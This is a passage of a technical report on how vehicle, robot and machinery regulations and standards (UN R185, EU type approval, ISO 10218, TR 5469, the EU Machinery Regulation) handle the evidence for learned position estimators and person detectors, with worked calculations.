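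The required records would not reveal it either. Vehicles must record 17 kinds of event, such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. For each event, they store the reason, the date, the vehicle's coordinates, the software version and the time to within one second. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 20 m in that time. The required data do not include the system's estimates of where other road users were, although investigators relied on a record of such estimates after the Tempe crash.

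#### Automated parking

The EU limits most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. In January 2026, Transport Commissioner Tzitzikostas (2026) called this limit the biggest remaining barrier and said the Commission was working to remove it. In March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) made it possible to lift the limit for cars that park themselves and added more specific tests for them.

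The manufacturer states the smallest road user that the car can detect, the distance at which it reacts and a top speed of no more than 30 km/h. Testers then place an object of the stated size in up to eight locations, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and may add tests. Curves and ramps are good choices because they change what the sensors can detect. Even if the eight trials were independent, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence.

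The new text also mentions estimator error directly, which is rare. The car may continue if a temporary localisation error makes it appear to leave its permitted area and the system then confirms that it is still inside. The rule is sensible, since stopping for every brief error would block the car park. However, it sets no limit on the error's size or duration, so a reviewer has to get both figures from the manufacturer.

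### US federal policy

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, the country had no federal regulation specific to automated driving. General vehicle safety standards still apply, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to unconventional designs, including automated vehicles.

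In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA sought views on the draft UN rules before the June vote. Supporting the rules does not make them American law. The United States is expected to consider adopting them through its own process but may instead explain why it cannot adopt them, and Sidley thinks it almost certainly will not copy the text. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

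NHTSA's main regular source of evidence is crash reports, which it has required from companies since 2021. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed to keep collecting them for three years with lighter requirements. In a later notice, NHTSA asked to reinstate the collection, which suggests that the earlier approval had expired. These reports matter to outside reviewers because much of the public evidence on automated vehicles comes from them.

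The table compares the main kinds of evidence in the three systems.

| | UN Regulation 185 | EU type approval | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | objection period still open | in force, with most uses limited to small series | no general approval scheme |
| Safety argument | safety case | documented safety concept | no general requirement |
| Management-system audit | yes | yes | no general requirement |
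| Scenario, track and road tests | yes, with simulation | yes, with simulation | manufacturer's choice |
| Reports from service | yes | yes | crash reports |
| Detailed review of the estimator | at the authority's discretion | at the authority's discretion | possible in a defect investigation |

None of the three requires a manufacturer to provide a noise covariance, a consistency test or an explanation of how a network reaches its estimates. An authority with enough expertise could still request them.

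### Crash rates of a deployed service

The largest body of evidence from driverless cars comes from Waymo, an American taxi service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers its driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025.

The comparison group was human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. The researchers calculated these drivers' crash rates from police and mileage records, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also allowed for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.

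| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower |
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |

The reduction at intersections has a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the rates for human drivers depend on their corrections for location and missing reports. But moderate mistakes in those corrections could not explain differences this large. The study is strong evidence that the service injured fewer people than human drivers would have on similar roads.

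The results are much weaker evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles of human driving. The results also cannot show how the cars would perform in snow or in a city where they have never driven.

The estimator is only one of many influences on the crash rate, along with the cars' several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, cautious driving rules and remote staff who can advise them. If the estimator badly misplaced another road user once in a million miles, and one in 100 of those errors caused an injury, 56.7 million miles would produce about 57 errors and 0.6 injury crashes. The study could not distinguish this estimator from one that made a tenth as many errors and caused 0.06 injury crashes. Waymo also changed its software during the period, so the total covers more than one version.

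Two minor crashes in Phoenix in December 2023 show how crash totals can hide prediction errors. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo attributed both crashes to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the tow truck and the pickup, updated its software and recalled 444 vehicles. Nobody was injured, so the crashes would not have changed the injury rates. Waymo's engineers found the cause by examining the software's predictions, which crash totals do not include.

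## What robot and machinery standards ask for

The road vehicle rules leave the size of an estimator's errors to the manufacturer. Robot safety has a formula that includes it as a separate term. The formula gives the protective separation distance, the shortest gap allowed between a person and a moving robot:

distance = person's travel + robot's travel + stopping distance + C + Z(person) + Z(robot)

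The table applies it to a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and needs another 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 1.6 m/s for 0.4 s |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 1 m/s for 0.1 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | steady braking from 1 m/s in 0.3 s |
| C, how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | type and position of the sensor |
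| Z(person), uncertainty of the person's position | 0.10 m | accuracy of the sensor |
| Z(robot), uncertainty of the robot's position | 0.01 m | accuracy of the robot |
| Total | 1.20 m | |

The robot has to slow down or stop before the gap falls below 1.20 m. If the developer replaces the sensor with cameras and a learned person detector, and the position uncertainty rises from 0.10 m to 0.40 m, the minimum gap becomes 1.50 m.

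A reviewer can change any term and recalculate the distance. The German accident insurers' association DGUV uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s for both three-dimensional and flat detection zones. At a site where people might run at 3 m/s, the distance would be 1.76 m with the original sensor. At walking speed, a network that takes an extra 0.1 s to process each image would add 0.26 m, because both the person and the robot keep moving in that time. Halving the robot's speed with the same braking would reduce the distance to 1.10 m, even with an uncertainty of 0.40 m. A slower robot can therefore use a less accurate detector, provided that the 0.40 m figure is correct.

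The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to the machine safety consultancy IBF Solutions, the specification's content is now in ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, which ISO revised in 2025. The Robot Report also describes a merger of the two. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a separate companion, but it is probably the least reliable of the three sources, because it also lists better definitions of "anti-bribery functions" among the robot standard's improvements.

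### Evidence for the uncertainty term

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot safety project, attributes the uncertainty of a person's position to the resolution and tolerances of the sensor system. An engineer can measure these for a laser scanner by placing a target at known distances. A learned detector's error can also depend on the person's clothes, posture and background, and no data sheet lists these effects.

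To justify 0.10 m for the learned detector, the developer would have to test it in the site's own lighting on people of different sizes, standing, crouching and partly hidden. The developer would also have to measure their positions with a more accurate system for comparison. If 3,000 independent trials produced no error above 0.10 m, the rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 1,000, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. The standard's formula does not specify how often an error may exceed the stated uncertainty, so a reviewer should ask for that probability too.

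The larger figure needs evidence as well. A network that is usually accurate to 5 cm might occasionally assign a crouching person the distance of the wall two metres behind them, and an allowance of 0.40 m would not cover that error. The formula also has no term for a person the detector misses completely, and increasing the required distance would not make the robot stop for that person.

A developer could instead enter the uncertainty that the network outputs at each moment. The robot would then keep further away when this uncertainty was high, but this is safe only if the uncertainty is calibrated for the conditions at the site.

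Engineers can also test the whole safety function at once. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* describes a test that uses a high-speed camera to check robot arms with 3D laser sensors. In the example above, the person and the robot together cover 0.89 m, so a robot that reacts at exactly 1.20 m should stop with 0.31 m left. A similar test would work for a learned detector, but each trial includes only one person in one posture. If the remaining gap is too small, the result alone does not show which term was wrong.

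### Performance levels and failure rates

The separation distance is useful only if the equipment that enforces it works. Two standards grade the reliability of that equipment. ISO 13849-1, for machine controls, has performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, although machines rarely need level 4. The levels correspond roughly as follows.

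| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Highest rate of dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The older version of ISO 10218 often required performance level d regardless of what the robot did. SICK, which makes safety sensors, says in *More safety for humans and machines* that the new version sets a level for each safety function based on its risk. IBF Solutions adds that robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b.

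Engineers calculate these rates from the failure rates of parts. If a sensor's electronics fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, they are within the limit for level c. A self-test that detects 90% of these failures and stops the robot reduces the rate of undetected dangerous failures to 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within the limit for level d. The arithmetic is sound because worn-out parts fail at random and a self-test can detect the failures. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the architecture and the software.

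A trained network can fail to detect a person even when every part is working. It would probably miss the same person in the same posture again, and a self-test with a stored image would not reveal the problem. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or process can remove. As in aviation, software has no failure-rate target.

A network's hourly failure rate also depends on where it is used. If ten people an hour approach the robot, level d allows one dangerous miss in 10 million approaches, compared with one in a million at a site with one person an hour. The sensor's electronics would have the same failure rate at both sites. If the detector found everyone in 10,000 independent test approaches, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, or 3 × 10⁻³ per hour at the busier site, which is 3,000 times the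 rate level d allows.

### Sensor and truck standards

IEC TS 62998 covers sensors that protect people from machines, and IEC 61496 covers protective equipment such as light curtains and laser scanners. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains how an engineer can divide the detection of a person into smaller requirements under these two standards. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurement points must return a value within a stated tolerance.

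This works well when the errors of different points are unrelated. If 20 points fell on a person and each was independently wrong 1% of the time, more than half would almost never be wrong at once. But a network that mistakes a grey jacket for a grey wall could get all 20 wrong together. A developer who applies these requirements to a network therefore also has to test how its errors are related.

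ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as those that carry goods around warehouses. It requires performance level d for detecting people, and its tests use cylinders of fixed sizes to represent a standing leg and a person lying down. Cylinders make the test repeatable and suit a laser scanner, which detects any solid object in its path, but they are a poor test of a network trained on photographs of people. Such a network might ignore a cylinder and still detect people reliably, or a developer could add cylinders to the training data and pass the test without making the network any better at detecting people.

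### Classes of AI in TR 5469

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The document itself contains guidance and no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, developers can apply the existing standards in full.
- In Class II, the existing standards cover only part of the problem, but other methods can fill the gap.
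- In Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

The class depends partly on whether people can understand the model's parameters. Engineers who set parameters by hand use their knowledge of the application, and reviewers can assess that knowledge in the usual way. Parameters learned from data can also qualify for Class I if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. By this reasoning, a Kalman filter with 31 trained covariance entries could belong in Class I, although a reviewer would have to accept that the entries may no longer describe sensor noise. KalmanNet, with its tens of thousands of weights, would at best be in Class II.

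TR 5469 lists five reasons why networks are hard to verify. Three are limited test coverage, outputs that are hard to predict, and conditions that drift away from the training data. The other two concern what developers can state and check separately. Training data replace a written specification, so developers have no separate statements to trace. Even a requirement to detect every pedestrian leaves unclear whether that includes a person in a wheelchair.

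Developers also cannot separate one safety measure from another in a network. In a conventional system, they match each hazard to one or more measures and test each measure separately. Changing C in the separation formula, for example, has no effect on the other five terms. If a network misses people in wheelchairs, developers can add images of wheelchairs and retrain it, but the new weights might make it miss people carrying boxes, so they have to repeat all the tests.

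To make up for this, TR 5469 recommends linking the data to the hazard analysis. Developers should check that each hazardous situation appears in the data, that the test data cover its reasonable variations, that there are enough varied examples, and that small changes to an input do not alter the result. A reviewer can audit these links one by one.

TR 5469 also allows a statistical evaluation in which test data can include more of the rare, dangerous cases than normal use would. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a crouching person. If a detector finds 3,000 crouching people without a miss, its miss rate for them is below one in 1,000, so it misses a crouching person in fewer than one in a million approaches. Random sampling would need about 3 million approaches to include as many crouching people. This reduction in test data depends on the stated frequency of crouching, which a reviewer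 can check at the site. The evaluation also assumes that the test data are similar enough to what the robot will meet in use.

### A warehouse robot with a learned stop function

TR 5469 applies these ideas to an example robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The robot has no certificate, but the example shows how a developer could divide the evidence. The safety functions are separate from the software for localization, mapping and navigation, and only one safety function, the protective stop, uses machine learning.

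| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cameras | existing standards |
| Network that estimates the distance to each point in the image | additional methods for Class II |
| Conversion of the distances into a 3D view | existing standards |
| Check for anything too close | existing standards |
| Stop signal to the motor | existing standards |
| Emergency stop and speed limit | existing standards |

A conventional check decides when to stop, but it uses distances estimated by a neural network. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It needs 1.2 m to stop, so the designer sets the check to trigger a stop at 1.3 m. If the network overestimates distances by 20%, the robot starts to react when a stationary person is only 1.08 m away and hits them at about 0.6 m/s. An assessor could correctly verify the check and the brakes and still approve a dangerous robot.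 The 0.1 m margin relies on the stated assumption that the network won't overestimate the distance by more than that, and this assumption needs its own evidence.

In this design, the robot's position estimator is outside the safety functions, so the robot can still stop for people when it is lost. TR 5469 allows AI of any class, even AI that keeps learning in use, if it is isolated well enough to have no effect on a safety function. Isolation is an attractive way to use a learned position estimator because hardly anyone then has to justify the estimator's accuracy.

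The isolation may be less complete than it looks. TR 5469 has a separate category for AI that affects how often a safety function has to act. If the protective stop fails once in 10,000 uses and has to act once a day, it will fail about once in 27 years. If the robot misjudges its position and drives towards people ten times a day, the time between failures drops to less than three years. The robot can also suspend some of its protection, for instance to approach a loading station. If it uses its estimated position to decide when, the estimator becomes part of the safety function.

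### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. According to the British standards body BSI, existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body, says that Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing standards and Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, from the Serbian standards body, lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose voting period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the specification is final, a developer and an assessor have to agree on what evidence is enough for a Class II network.

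### The EU Machinery Regulation

Most of these standards are voluntary, but the law may require an independent assessment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers industrial robots and driverless trucks but excludes ordinary road vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, manufacturers cannot certify their own products in six categories. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must examine them. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* describes a second, machinery with such AI systems built in.

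EU-OSHA, the European agency for safety at work, lists the assessment procedures set out in the Regulation's annexes. Under type-examination, the notified body examines the design. Under full quality assurance, it approves and audits the manufacturer's quality system. Under unit verification, it examines an individual machine. In a declared emergency, a member state can waive the notified body's involvement for certain products, but the manufacturer must still demonstrate compliance another way.

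The Commission can add categories to the list if they pose a serious risk and meet at least one further condition. One condition is that the existing methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason to involve an outside body, but the body may have no better method than the manufacturer.

Under the Regulation, a safety component can be software alone. It must be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A person detector that a factory adds to its robot would usually qualify, but the estimator that the robot needs to navigate probably would not. The manufacturer still has to show that the whole machine is safe.

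The Regulation requires a protective device to stop the moving parts if one of its components is missing or fails. A camera system can meet this requirement by stopping the robot when a cable breaks. The requirement does not cover a network that fails to detect a person, because no component is missing or broken. A separate rule requires that people be unable to reach the parts while the parts are moving, and the manufacturer of a learned detector would find compliance with that rule much harder to demonstrate.

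The Regulation also defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. An authority that obtained a detector's source code in this sense would have the program that runs the network, but would learn little from it about how the trained weights respond to a crouching person.

### The meaning of "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for a broader reading that includes networks whose weights are fixed after training, because their behaviour was still learned. Nemko Digital also treats any AI system with a safety function as high-risk. Both companies sell services to manufacturers who have to comply, so they have a commercial interest in the broader reading.

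The choice of reading matters because most deployed networks have fixed weights. The warehouse robot's distance network would need an outside assessment under the broader reading but might not under the narrow one. The broader reading suits the risk better, since nobody can read the network's assumptions whether or not its weights are fixed. But the word "evolving" supports the narrow reading, because a network with fixed weights no longer changes.

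Intertek's reasoning could also cover too many systems. Intertek cites the ability to respond to patterns that were not in the training data, but a Kalman filter also responds to readings that nobody has seen before. A filter whose 31 covariance entries came from training might therefore need an outside assessment, even though a reviewer can print and vary all of them. A manufacturer who is unsure should probably ask a notified body before the design is final.

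### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act interact. A robot with a learned safety function could have fallen under both. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

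*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment's text, under which the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. That could be a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. In the meantime, the general safety requirements still apply, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation itself are not yet available.

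A separate draft law could affect this gap. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are lacking.

The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the measure used. If the Commission copies this requirement unchanged, a manufacturer could probably meet it with an average detection score. An engineer could not use that score to determine whether to enter 0.10 m or 0.40 m in the separation formula.
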